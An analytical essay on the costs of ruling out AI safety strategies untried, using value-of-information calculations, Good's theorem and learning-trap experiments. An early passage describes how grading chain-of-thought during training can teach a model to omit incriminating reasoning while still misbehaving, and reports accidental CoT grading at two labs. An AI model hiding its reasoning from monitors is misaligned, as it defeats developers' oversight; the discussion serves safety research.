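# What Is Lost When a Kind of AI Safety Strategy Is Never Tried

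## What it means to rule out a strategy without trying it

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. It includes technical research on how AI systems behave, policies inside the companies that build them, government regulation, and the funding and advocacy that support this work. Much of it could backfire. A safety technique may make a dangerous product look trustworthy, and a regulation may slow careful developers while careless ones carry on. People fear this enough to rule out some kinds of work entirely before trying them. Doing so may well prevent a disaster, but it also means that nobody finds out whether the fear was right.

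A *strategy class* is a group of interventions that people judge together, such as "slow AI development". *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) includes in that class a general fall in funding, a shift of researchers from riskier projects to safer ones, a halt to certain kinds of system until someone can show that they are safe, limits on the supply of computing power, and changes to how journals publish results. These measures have little in common apart from their effect on speed, so anyone who condemns the whole class needs a reason that applies to every measure in it.

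The *sign* of an intervention is whether its net effect is good (positive) or bad (negative), whatever its size. Even the sign of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, is uncertain. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky, who works at the AI company Anthropic, says a promising technique might draw people away from another approach that would have worked, or persuade them that they have solved a problem when they have not. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put the odds that such work helps rather than hurts at roughly 60/40 over the next few decades. Karnofsky thought the odds were worse than 51/49 for effects on the very long run. If the possible gain and loss are equally large, the expected benefit is one fifth of that amount at 60/40 odds and one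 fiftieth at 51/49, so an intervention can have enormous effects in either direction and still have an average effect near zero.

The *default* is what happens if nobody uses the strategy. For slowing AI, the default is development at whatever pace companies, investors and governments would otherwise choose. Calculations use the default as a reference point with a value of zero, which doesn't mean it is safe. A strategy with a positive sign improves on the default, but things may still go badly.

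Finally, a *categorical exclusion* is a rule against every member of a strategy class, which people apply without judging each case. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI, for example, aims never to let a grader score this reasoning directly during reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training that rewards some outputs over others. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to leave out the incriminating thoughts and still misbehave. Staff try to avoid all such grading, without asking whether a particular grader would do damage in a particular run.

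### Use, trials and study

A rule can forbid full-scale use of a strategy, small trials of it, or even study and discussion of it. Each prohibition prevents us from learning different things.

If a rule forbids only full-scale use, researchers can still run experiments, but they lose the evidence that only full-scale use can produce: how a technique performs in a finished product, after long training, and once users and competitors have reacted. OpenAI's rule seems close to this type, since the company had already shown that grading the reasoning can make it misleading. Accidental grading later provided some of the missing evidence. A new automated system found that graders had scored chains of thought in some of the training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well monitors could use the reasoning to detect misbehaviour, though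 it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with that analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

OpenAI was not alone in this. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, and the error went unnoticed across several models. So there may be some evidence about a practice even when a company avoids it on principle. Such accidents are a poor substitute for a planned trial, because nobody chose the amount of exposure or set up a comparison in advance. OpenAI kept its policy on the ground that enough pressure of this kind should eventually degrade the reasoning, and a small accidental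 amount is weak evidence about whether a large amount would.

Banning trials of a strategy means giving up direct evidence of whether it helps or harms. For example, Grace reports that the FDA, the US drug regulator, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Laboratory work does not need human trials, but only human trials can show whether a vaccine protects people or injures them. The death toll does not measure the harm the ban caused, since it is possible that no vaccine would have worked or that the early candidates would have done harm.

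How much is lost by banning trials also depends on whom the ban covers. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky tentatively advises people to avoid AI companions (chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners) and not even to experiment with them, since they may be, or may become, something like addictive drugs. Wiblin replies that other people could volunteer to test them. Someone who abstains can still learn from those volunteers, at least where their experience carries over, but a law that binds everyone leaves no volunteers to learn from.

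Forbidding people to study or discuss a class of strategies keeps them from learning what the options are. People who never discuss the class do not list its members, notice that some are milder than others, or work out what an inexpensive trial would look like. They may not even know that a trial is possible. Grace's complaint that people worried about AI dismissed slowing it down without much thought is about this kind of loss. Study usually takes far fewer resources than use and carries less danger, so a ban on study needs a stronger defence than a ban on use, though some subjects are dangerous even to research. In practice, a field that agrees not to use a strategy can easily stop funding research on it too, without anyone having decided that the research was harmful.

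### Who makes such rules, and why

The form an exclusion takes affects how it can later be reversed. A law covers everyone in its territory until officials revoke it. A company policy covers only that company, so competitors can still try the strategy and publish the missing evidence. An unwritten norm is harder to reverse because it may have no author, date or agreed reasons, so nobody has the job of reviewing it when new evidence arrives. Grace describes a "quasi-taboo" on slowing AI, for example, and some researchers treat training on a model's internals, the numerical activity inside the network, as a forbidden technique. Scientists have sometimes made such rules explicit. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, organised a moratorium on their own work and later replaced it with guidelines that prohibited only certain experiments.

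When a funder rules out an area, people can still do the work with other money, but that helps less when one funder dominates. Good Ventures, the philanthropy of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, announced that it would leave a handful of areas and by default enter no new ones for the time being. Research on whether digital minds could have interests that count morally was one example of excluded work given in *An update from Good Ventures*, a forum post from Open Philanthropy, which recommends grants to Good Ventures. The same post described the field's heavy reliance on a single funder as a structural risk. According to an October 2025 addition, digital minds work is open to funding again, and some other subjects, such as right-of-centre AI policy, are considered case by case.

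Fear of irreversible harm is probably the most common reason for excluding a whole class of strategies. If the first mistake could be impossible to undo, waiting for evidence of harm is a bad plan. Karnofsky's comparison of AI companions with addictive drugs follows this reasoning, because the experiment might leave the experimenter unable to stop.

Another reason is distrust of case-by-case judgement. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that people will always tend to overestimate how robustly good their actions are. If he is right, a committee that reviews projects one at a time, relying on what their advocates say, will approve too many harmful ones. A flat rule against the whole class of projects might do better because it keeps the advocates' optimism out of the decision. But someone also had to judge that the class was harmful, and that judgement can be overconfident too, so distrust of human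 judgement supports a flat rule only if people are better at judging classes of projects than individual ones.

Concerns about reputation and attention are a different kind of reason, since they don't depend on whether a strategy would help or do harm. Commenters under the forum post disagreed over whether concern for reputation explained the funder's decision. Good Ventures cited its leaders' limited time and energy, said the exits did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and conceded that it was very likely leaving significant opportunities "on the table". The Cooperative AI Foundation excludes some kinds of work, including purely philosophical contributions, from one of its calls for proposals, but the list defines the call's scope and does not imply that the excluded work is harmful. Rules like these can prevent just as much learning as rules based on fear, but a successful trial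 elsewhere would not refute them, because they don't rest on a claim about harm.

### Never tried, and tried and dropped

People also abandon strategies after testing them, which is different from ruling them out untried. Sparse autoencoders are tools that break down the activity inside a language model into many components, in the hope that each one matches a concept a person can understand. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had put a lot of effort into them and wanted to know whether they were useful. The team tested them on a practical task, detecting when a user wants something harmful, and included disguised requests of kinds absent from the detectors' training data. A linear probe, a much simpler classifier, did almost perfectly. A detector that used a single component of the autoencoder could not fit even the training examples. One with about twenty components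 could, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team then gave the method lower priority, but kept it for some purposes, such as finding flaws in datasets, and said that it might return to the method if the main problems eased. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, later described the same team's broader move towards work it can check on today's models. The question here was whether the method was useful, not whether it was harmful, but the episode still shows how a trial helps critics. They can object to the choice of task, or build a better autoencoder and repeat the comparison. When nobody has tried a strategy, critics can only examine the original argument.

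Bans differ in a similar way. OpenAI's rule rests partly on evidence, since the company had shown that the harm can occur. Wei Dai's argument in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025) rests on reasoning about incentives. Dai argues that company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to allow the release of a system while safety problems that are obvious to them remain open. Solving those problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for problems that the same leaders cannot see. Dai concludes that work on the obvious problems, a very large class, has "low or even negative expected value". A funder who refused all such work because of this argument would be acting on a guess. The reasoning is not silly and the guess could be correct, but the funder would not have observed a solved problem that led to an earlier and worse release.

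The line between evidence and guesswork is blurry. OpenAI has evidence that grading the reasoning can do harm, and it extrapolates from that evidence when it applies the rule to every run, including runs where the effect might be negligible. Most bans probably mix the two, so it helps to ask whether a given ban rests mainly on evidence or on guesswork.

### The argument against forbidding a trial

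The case against ruling out even a small trial has five steps:

1. The sign of the strategy is uncertain.
2. A trial could change people's view of the sign.
3. A changed view would change what they do.
4. The expected gain from that change exceeds the trial's cost and danger.
5. So forbidding the trial is a mistake.

Each premise can be false. If Karnofsky is right that almost anything in AI safety could have unintended bad effects, it is often uncertain whether a strategy would help or harm, but not always. When earlier tests have already shown serious harm under the conditions that matter, another trial would mostly repeat them.

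The premise that a trial could change people's view looks weaker. A trial measures near effects, but whether a strategy does more good than harm may depend on distant ones. *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks on how safety work can backfire, includes an exchange about concentrating AI in a few hands, which could make loss of control over AI less likely but abuse of power by humans more likely. In it, Wiblin observes that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Someone at the high end may see concentration as regrettable but necessary, while someone at the low end will think it creates more risk than it removes. A pilot scheme with fewer companies would not show which estimate is right. *Quotes* also includes its compiler's doubt that anyone can weigh such effects precisely enough to tell whether an intervention helps or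 harms overall without making an arbitrary call. If that doubt is right in general, the argument fails for most of the field. The doubt seems less persuasive for narrower questions, such as whether a training method makes a model more deceptive, where much of the answer can be observed in the model.

Even informative results may change nothing. If a funder left an area for lack of time, good results there don't give it a reason to return. The people who learn from the trial may also not be the people who act on it. In remarks that *Quotes* reproduces, Karnofsky makes the related point that giving a government the option to go either way on a policy is not neutral, because nobody knows who will hold power later or what they will want. Evidence that a strategy works creates a similar option, which a reckless group could use badly even if a careful one would use it well.

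Weighing a trial's gain against its danger fails when the trial is itself the hazard. A small trial may still do great harm if the thing being tested can spread, or if the people running the trial cannot stop it. Ordinary drawbacks also matter, including the staff time a trial takes and the other trials the same people could have run.

The conclusion also does not follow from the premises, because they concern one trial and a categorical exclusion covers a whole class of them. An organisation might accept that a particular trial would be worth running and still keep the ban, because it does not trust itself to distinguish that trial from the many worse ones whose advocates would ask for the same exception.

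## How to calculate the information a ban gives up

Whether a trial is worth running depends on how likely the strategy is to help, how much it could gain or lose, how reliable the trial is, and what the trial costs. Numbers for these are enough to calculate the *value of information*, which is how much the expected outcome improves when people can base a decision on what they learn first. The expected outcome is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

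Ecologists use this measure to decide when to stop monitoring and act, according to *Using social values in the prioritization of research*, and health economists use it to choose which studies to fund. In *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) give the example of a policy that would halve air pollution from traffic. In their example, the authorities will adopt the policy only if they expect it to prevent more than 500 strokes a year. The best estimate is about 375, so on present evidence they would reject it. But the plausible range runs from about 120 to 800, so rejecting it might be a mistake. Further research is valuable only because it might raise the estimate above 500 and change the decision.

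### Perfect information

Let X be the net value of using a strategy compared with the default. Someone who must decide now can use the strategy, which is worth the average value E[X], or leave it alone, which is worth 0. They will pick whichever is larger, so their position is worth max(0, E[X]). Now suppose they could learn X exactly before deciding. They would use the strategy if X turned out to be positive and leave it alone otherwise, and so would end up with max(0, X). Since they don't yet know what they will learn, they have to average over the possibilities, which gives E[max(0, X)]. The gain from knowing is the difference:

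Value of perfect information = E[max(0, X)] − max(0, E[X])

Suppose a strategy has a 30% chance of being worth +10 and a 70% chance of being worth −10. Its expected value is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4. A ban is worth 0, so it is the better choice on the available evidence. Someone who knew in advance whether the strategy would help would use it only in the 30% of cases where it does, for an average of 0.3 × 10 = 3. The value of perfect information is therefore 3 − 0 = 3, and the ban gives up this amount compared with knowing the truth.

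When the odds are better, a ban also gives up the benefit of using the strategy. At Rob Wiblin's 60/40 odds and with the same stakes, using the strategy blindly is worth 2 on average, while someone who knew in advance whether it would work would average 6. A ban therefore gives up 6, of which 2 is the value of using the strategy blindly and 4 is the value of perfect information.

In the 30/70 example, the size of the possible harm doesn't change the value of perfect information. If the bad outcome is −100 instead of −10, blind use is worth −67, but perfect information is still worth 3. An informed person and a ban both avoid the harm, so their results differ only when the strategy helps. A terrible worst case does, however, make it much harder for a real trial to be reliable enough.

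### An imperfect trial

Perfect information sets an upper limit, as Jackson and colleagues note, because real studies leave some uncertainty. Suppose a trial gives a good reading 80% of the time when the strategy helps and 20% of the time when it harms. Multiplying these rates by the 30% and 70% chances gives the probability of each combination:

| | Good reading | Bad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy helps (+10) | 0.24 | 0.06 |
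| Strategy harms (−10) | 0.14 | 0.56 |

A good reading from the trial raises the chance that the strategy helps from 30% to 63%, which is enough to justify using it, while a bad reading lowers the chance to about 10%, so the ban stays. Someone who uses the strategy only after a good reading gains 10 with probability 0.24 and loses 10 with probability 0.14. The trial is therefore worth 2.4 − 1.4 = 1, a third of the value of perfect information.

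If the false-positive rate, the chance of a good reading when the strategy is harmful, rises from 20% to 40%, acting on a good reading is worth 2.4 − 2.8 = −0.4. Even after a good reading, the strategy is then more likely to harm than to help, so no reading justifies using it and the trial is worth nothing. A good reading would still raise people's *credence* that the strategy helps (the probability they assign to that claim) from 30% to 46%, but they would keep the ban either way. With these stakes, the trial has value only if the false-positive rate is below about 34%.

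People's starting credence can also make a trial useless. With the original error rates and equal stakes, someone who starts below 20% would keep the ban even after a good reading, and someone who starts above 80% would use the strategy even after a bad one. The trial has some value between those limits, and its value is highest, at 3, for someone who starts at 50%.

If the bad outcome is −100, people should use the strategy after a good reading only if they are then at least 91% sure that it helps. Acting on a good reading is worth 2.4 minus 70 times the false-positive rate, so that rate must be below about 3.4%. Even a trial that never missed a helpful strategy would need a false-positive rate below 4.3%. When the possible harm is much larger than the possible gain, it makes sense to design the trial mainly to avoid false positives, even if it misses some strategies that would have helped.

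### Charging for the trial

So far the trial has been free. Jackson and colleagues subtract a study's cost from the value of the information it provides, and the same step works for danger. Let c be the direct cost, such as staff time and computing, and let q be the probability that the trial itself causes an irreparable loss of size L, one that no later choice can make good. The trial in the example pays only if

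1 > c + qL

If L is 1,000, a hundred times what the strategy could gain, and the direct cost c is zero, then q must be below 0.1%. If c is 0.5, the limit falls to 0.05%. With c at zero, a more accurate trial could raise the limit to at most 0.3%, because perfect information is worth no more than 3.

Applying a trial's result more widely can increase the value of its information more than improving its accuracy does. Health economists multiply the benefit per person by the number of people the decision will affect. If ten organisations faced the same choice with the same stakes and all learned from one trial, its information would be worth 10 and they could tolerate a q of up to 1%. This assumes that the result applies to all ten and that the danger arises only once.

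It is hard to show that q is below 0.1%. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the probability of disaster *if the argument behind the calculation is sound*. To get the probability that people need for a decision, they have to include the chance that the argument is wrong:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

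Ord and colleagues use retractions of medical papers to estimate roughly how common flaws are. One analysis estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Serious flaws are probably more common than that, since many never lead to a retraction.

Suppose a team calculates a one-in-a-million chance that its trial will cause the irreparable loss. If there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed, and a 10% chance of the loss if so, the real q is slightly over 0.1%, and the danger cancels the whole value of the trial. Almost all of that 0.1% comes from the chance that the argument is flawed, so refining the original calculation from one in a million to one in a billion would make almost no difference. A second argument for safety that doesn't depend on the first would lower q, because both would then have to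 fail.

### Free information and Good's theorem

If a trial is free and endangers nobody, refusing it never seems sensible. The statistician I. J. Good proved a general result of this kind in 1967. *Good's theorem* is that free information never lowers a person's expected utility, where utility measures how much they value an outcome. Such information raises expected utility whenever a result they think possible would change their choice for the better. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument back to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had also sketched a version in a note he never published.

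The proof, which Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*, depends on whether people add or choose first. In the worked example, using the strategy contributes +1 to the expected value from the cases with a good reading (2.4 − 1.4) and −5 from the cases with a bad reading (0.6 − 5.6). Not using it contributes 0 in both. Someone who decides without the trial has to pick one option for all the cases, so they add up each option's contributions and then take the larger total: max(1 − 5, 0) = 0. Someone who waits for the reading can pick the better option for each reading and then add: max(1, 0) + max(−5, 0) = 1. Waiting never gives a smaller total, because a person who has seen the reading can always do what they would have done without it.

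This result holds only on average, so free information can still make things worse in a particular case. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, points out that even true evidence can mislead. In the example, the trial has a 14% chance of leading people to use a harmful strategy that the ban would have stopped. Under the theorem, that risk is acceptable because the trial also has a 24% chance of finding a helpful strategy.

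The theorem also needs several assumptions, and a trial of a contested strategy may well break some of them. One is that getting the information doesn't change what the options are worth. Skyrms illustrates a violation with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. A trial that teaches reckless groups how to use a dangerous technique has a similar defect, because it changes the decision it was meant to inform. In a milder case from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a person who wants to read a crime novel for the suspense would rather not find out who the villain is before choosing a book. The philosopher Wheeler describes the usual reply that such cases are not real exceptions because they involve a hidden cost of learning. Who is right makes little difference to a decision about a ban, as long as c or qL includes that cost.

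Another assumption is that people know they will interpret the result correctly and then choose the best option. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from an experiment and then picks the worst act available. A more ordinary failure is that the people who built a technique become attached to it. Suppose that after a bad reading they use it anyway with probability r. The trial is then worth 1 − 5r, which is negative once r exceeds 20%. An organisation that expects r to be above 20% does better to keep the ban, even if the trial is free and perfectly safe. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that "look before you leap" is wrong as general advice. They think people should make their act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking is rational only when it is a way of doing that.

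The evidence must also come in a suitable form. Pettigrew describes a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner will answer "rose or teal" if it is either of those, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. A bet on the colour wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. Before asking, a person should refuse the bet, since they have only one chance in three of winning. If they take either answer at face value, they will think teal has a 50% chance and accept. Asking makes them worse off on average, even though every answer is true, because they now always take a bad bet. A trial can have the same effect if the people running it always report some true finding in the strategy's favour and readers don't allow for that.

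Good's proof also assumes that people maximise expected utility. Pettigrew explains that the theorem fails under some theories of choice that allow extra caution about risk. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem does not extend to credences that cannot be expressed as single numbers.

### Weakly supported beliefs

People who rule out a strategy without trying it usually have little evidence about whether it helps. In *The Moral Value of Information*, a talk about how to do good effectively, Askell (2017) argues that this lack of evidence makes information about the strategy more valuable.

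Askell's argument starts with two coins. One is untested, and the other has landed heads about half the time in a million tosses. A sensible person puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 50% for both. But five heads in a row would considerably raise their estimate for the untested coin and barely change it for the other. Askell calls a credence *resilient* if new evidence is unlikely to move it much.

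Askell then applies this to medicine. Drugs A and B each cost $100 and each work on only one of two diseases that doctors cannot tell apart, so either drug adds five years of life on average. Many trials support these figures. Drug C costs the same and works on both diseases, but it has had only one trial. Askell supposes that it is equally likely to add two years or ten, so a doctor who goes by averages prescribes it for its expected six years. If another trial showed that Drug C adds only two years, the doctor would switch back to A or B, and each later patient would gain three years. There is a 50% chance of that, so the trial adds an average of 1.5 years per patient. Askell concludes that with more than 2,000 patients, a $5,000 trial of Drug C does more good than spending the money on any of the drugs. (Her figures seem to imply a threshold of about 200 patients, since $5,000 spent on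 Drug C buys 300 years of life.) Another trial of A or B would add almost no value, because its result would be unlikely to change anyone's mind.

Askell concludes that when two interventions have similar expected value, we should generally favour investing in the one with less evidence behind it. This counts against banning an untried strategy only if someone can obtain the missing evidence and that evidence would change the decision. Askell accepts part of this, since she lists low information costs among the conditions that make exploring worthwhile.

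Two people might both put the chance that a strategy helps at 30%, one after years of mixed results and the other as a guess. Perfect information would be worth 3 to each of them. A trial would be worth more to the guesser only because the guesser may still have evidence that is easy to collect, which the other person has probably used up. If whether the strategy helps or harms depends on distant effects that a trial cannot measure, a good result might be just as common for a harmful strategy as for a helpful one. Everyone's estimate would then stay at 30% and the trial would be worth nothing, however weak the support for that 30%.

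Evidence that changes people's minds may not change what they do either. *What do you need to know to make a decision*, a forum post with a checklist for this kind of problem, includes whether knowing more would change the decision. In the earlier case where the bad outcome is −100, one experiment might raise someone's credence from 30% to 80%. Their original credence was then not at all resilient, but using the strategy would still be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so they should keep the ban.

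The drug example is also unusually favourable to experiments because every drug in it extends life and each trial costs only money. With an untried AI safety strategy, learning whether it helps or harms is valuable because we don't know, but we may also not know what the trial itself would do, in which case nobody has a well-supported estimate of q. I think weak support is a good reason to look for a low-risk, informative test, but it is not evidence that such a test exists.

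### Which numbers are hardest to estimate

All the inputs in the worked example, including the 30% chance of success and the loss of 1,000, are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real strategy. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on assessing risk in public debate, observes that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that people have to extract them from experts' qualitative judgements. It argues that there is no alternative to using these rough estimates when doing nothing is just one of the options. This applies to bans, since the people who keep a ban are also relying on guesses about X.

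Some of the guesses can be rough. The direct cost c is usually the easiest to estimate, because it is mostly salaries and equipment. The starting credence is harder, but in the equal-stakes example a trial has some value for anyone whose credence is between 20% and 80%. People who disagree a lot about the strategy might therefore still agree to test it.

The false-positive rate is harder to estimate. Estimating it from experience would require a record of how often small trials made harmful strategies look good, and no such record exists for a class of strategies that nobody has tried. When the possible gain and loss are equal, it may be enough to argue that the rate is below a third. When the loss is ten times the gain, someone has to defend a figure below 3.4%, and I doubt informal judgement can do that for most real strategies.

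The danger of the trial, given by q and L, is probably the hardest part to estimate. Nobody can measure q by repeating a trial thousands of times and counting the disasters. L has to be on the same scale as X, which may mean comparing a permanent loss of human control over AI with a modest improvement in how well developers can monitor their models. People can easily disagree about that comparison by a factor of ten, and the largest q they would accept then differs by the same factor.

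The formula also puts no limit on L, so an opponent could block any trial by claiming that it might cause an enormous enough loss. *Big Bang, Low Bar* discusses this objection, known as Pascal's mugging, and replies that it isn't really relevant to AI because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. That seems right about AI development as a whole, but it is less convincing for a small experiment with one training method, where the chance of causing a catastrophe may be tiny. An opponent who claims a very large L for such an experiment should at least have to describe how it would cause the loss, so that others can judge how likely that is.

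## Why a mistaken belief behind a ban can last

When people use a strategy, they see how it turns out and can change their minds about it. A ban prevents them from learning this way, so a mistaken belief that a strategy is harmful can last much longer than a mistaken belief that it helps.

People who overrate an option keep using it until disappointing results lower their opinion, but people who underrate it stop using it and so get no results that could raise their opinion. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), Denrell and March call this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. They conclude that learning from experience is biased against risky and novel options, even when nobody dislikes risk or novelty as such.

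Suppose a strategy's true value is 0, the same as the default. Each use gives a reading of +1 or −1 with equal chance, and users stop for good once the average of their readings falls below 0. Half of them get −1 first and stop, believing that the strategy is worth −1. One user in eight gets +1, −1, −1 and stops with an average of −1/3, and one in sixteen stops after five readings with an average of −1/5. If they can go on indefinitely, everyone eventually stops, and the average final belief is about −0.57, even though the readings were fair and everyone did the arithmetic correctly. If they had all committed to ten readings in advance, their beliefs would have averaged 0.

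Users lose nothing by dropping that strategy, since it is no better than the default. Suppose instead that good readings come up 60% of the time, so the strategy is worth +0.2 per use. Then 40% of users drop it after one reading, and two-thirds drop it eventually. If good readings come up only 40% of the time, the strategy is harmful and everyone eventually drops it. So the only permanent mistake is dropping a good strategy.

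Denrell and March found that the bias shrinks when people adapt slowly or remember results less reliably, because a single bad result is then less likely to make them quit. But they also persist longer with options that really are bad. *Cautious Exploitation* simulates organisations that choose among many options and get noisy results. The organisations did well when they revised their beliefs slowly and nearly always chose the option they currently rated highest. Slow revision would make one unlucky result less likely to lead to a ban, but it would also make people slower to respond to evidence against an existing ban.

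### Cutting back instead of stopping

People often reduce their use of something without giving it up. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that this also produces a bias. In one example, the true value is 0 and the readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A learner takes two readings, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The learner's final average has a mean of −0.141 and is negative 58.7% of the time, because ten more readings correct a misleading start better than one does. On average, a first average of +1 shrinks to 1/6, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3.

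If the learner takes k readings at first, then h more after a positive average or l more after a negative one, and the standard deviation is σ, the bias is

Average error = −σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)]

Noisier readings therefore make the bias worse. When l is 0, which represents giving up completely after a bad start, the average error is −0.235. One more reading removes about 40% of that error, which is a reason to cut back on a doubtful strategy before abandoning it, as long as the extra reading is safe.

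Denrell also considers Bayesian learners, who start with a *prior*, the belief they hold before any readings, and give a small sample less weight than a large one when they revise it. Their beliefs have no bias on average, but most of them still end up pessimistic. When the true value is equally likely to be above or below 0, 53.4% of them finish with a negative belief, and with noisier readings 57.7% do. The pessimists took fewer readings, so they tend to hold milder views than the optimists. If a field decides by majority vote whether a strategy is harmful, it may therefore lean towards "harmful" even when everyone has reasoned well. Asking how much evidence each person has seen would help.

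### Experiments on learning traps

In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004) asked 88 students to play a computer game in which they survived by eating beans. Some kinds of bean added 10 units of energy and others removed 10. Players learned what a bean did only if they ate it. In a test afterwards, they correctly classified 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones. Players who wrongly thought a bean was good found out when they ate it, but they avoided beans they thought were bad and so didn't discover when they were wrong.

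To check whether the students had simply remembered bad outcomes better, Fazio and colleagues ran a second version with 208 students and told half of them what each rejected bean would have done. The gap between what students learned about good and bad beans disappeared in that half and remained in the other. In a later version, good beans gained 10 points and bad ones lost 2 for some players, while for others good beans gained 2 and bad ones lost 10. The players who faced the large losses had good reason to be careful, and they chose beans less often (63% of the time against 73%). Their caution left them with a worse idea of which beans were good, and the gap in what they learned was wider.

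A rule against a whole class of strategies adds another problem, because people may judge the class by its worst members. In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015), 101 people collected honey from cartoon bees that varied in four features. Only bees with one particular combination of two of those features were dangerous. For instance, spotted bees with double wings might sting while all other bees were harmless. Participants earned 2 cents for harvesting from a harmless bee and lost 10 cents when stung.

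After 64 rounds, people who had seen results only when they harvested made the correct choice on 71.5% of test trials, compared with 81.5% for people who had also learned what the bees they avoided would have done. The first group relied more on a single feature, such as avoiding all spotted bees. Anyone who follows that rule never approaches the harmless spotted bees and so never discovers that the rule is too broad. A ban on a whole class can go wrong in the same way if people judge the class by one harmful member. In this experiment, though, the two groups' average earnings did not differ significantly.

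Rich and Gureckis call a lasting false belief of this kind a *learning trap*. In a computer simulation of the task, they gave one learner results only for the options it chose, and gave another the same number of results from randomly selected options. Only the first developed the lasting false belief. It did so because it avoided the cases that could have corrected the belief, and not just because it had little information.

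Other experiments have mostly supported these findings. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) reports that people still fell into the trap under several interventions that should have helped. FORRT's register of replication attempts lists two successful outcomes and one mixed outcome for that paper. In *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (2021), the trap was weaker when losses were frequent, so it may matter most for classes whose members are mostly harmless. *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments* reports two experiments with 316 people in which the rule changed partway through, and people already in the trap were unlikely to notice. Because AI systems change quickly, a ban on an AI strategy could outlast the conditions that justified it in the same way.

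The simplest version of the effect, where one unlucky experience puts someone off one option, has less support. Denrell describes the experimental evidence for the hot stove effect as good, but Rich and Gureckis say this version has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. Evidence from outside the laboratory can be explained in other ways. *Hot Stove Effect*, an online summary of the research, cites a finding that executives who had worked at firms hit by bankruptcy or other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less. That fits the theory, but those executives may have learned something true about debt.

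### When nobody has tried the strategy

The hot stove effect begins with a bad experience. If nobody has tried a strategy, the belief that it is harmful is a prior that no result has changed. The remedies that Denrell and March describe don't help in this case, because there is no unlucky result to discount or forget.

Even so, most of the errors that last will be pessimistic. Suppose a field considers 100 strategies, half helpful and half harmful, and its first guess about each is right 70% of the time. It tries the 50 it expects to help, finds that 15 are harmful, and drops those. It excludes the other 50 and never learns that 15 of them would have helped. The only mistakes left are its beliefs that those 15 are harmful. But it corrected its other 15 mistakes by using harmful strategies, which would be a terrible way to learn if even one of them could do irreparable damage.

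The quality of the prior belief therefore matters a great deal, and people often base it on how closely a new option resembles familiar ones. Fazio and colleagues also tested their 88 students on beans that had not appeared in the game. These were as likely to resemble good beans as bad ones, but the students judged them bad about 62% of the time. They also tended to judge a bean bad when it was exactly halfway between the nearest good and bad ones. In the second version, this tendency was just as strong among players who had learned the effect of every bean in the game, so knowing more about familiar options did not make people less pessimistic about new ones. Losses and gains were equal here, whereas such pessimism could be sensible when losses are larger.

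People may also become more confident without learning anything. Rich and Gureckis mention experiments suggesting that people who avoid something may remember the outcome they expected as if it had happened. If that applies to bans, people could feel that years without trying the strategy had given them evidence against it.

### When it is rational to stop learning

A mistaken belief can last even when people reason well. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, young children explored more than adults in a learning-trap task and understood its true structure better. But the losses from exploring can outweigh the value of the knowledge gained, so stopping may be the best choice available.

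*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) proves that a seller choosing between two prices can settle on the worse one for good, even when following the best possible policy. The seller doesn't know how many customers will buy at each price, just as the player of a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers, doesn't know each lever's average payout. After an unlucky run at the better price, the expected benefit of trying it again may be too small to cover the profit the seller expects to lose by doing so.

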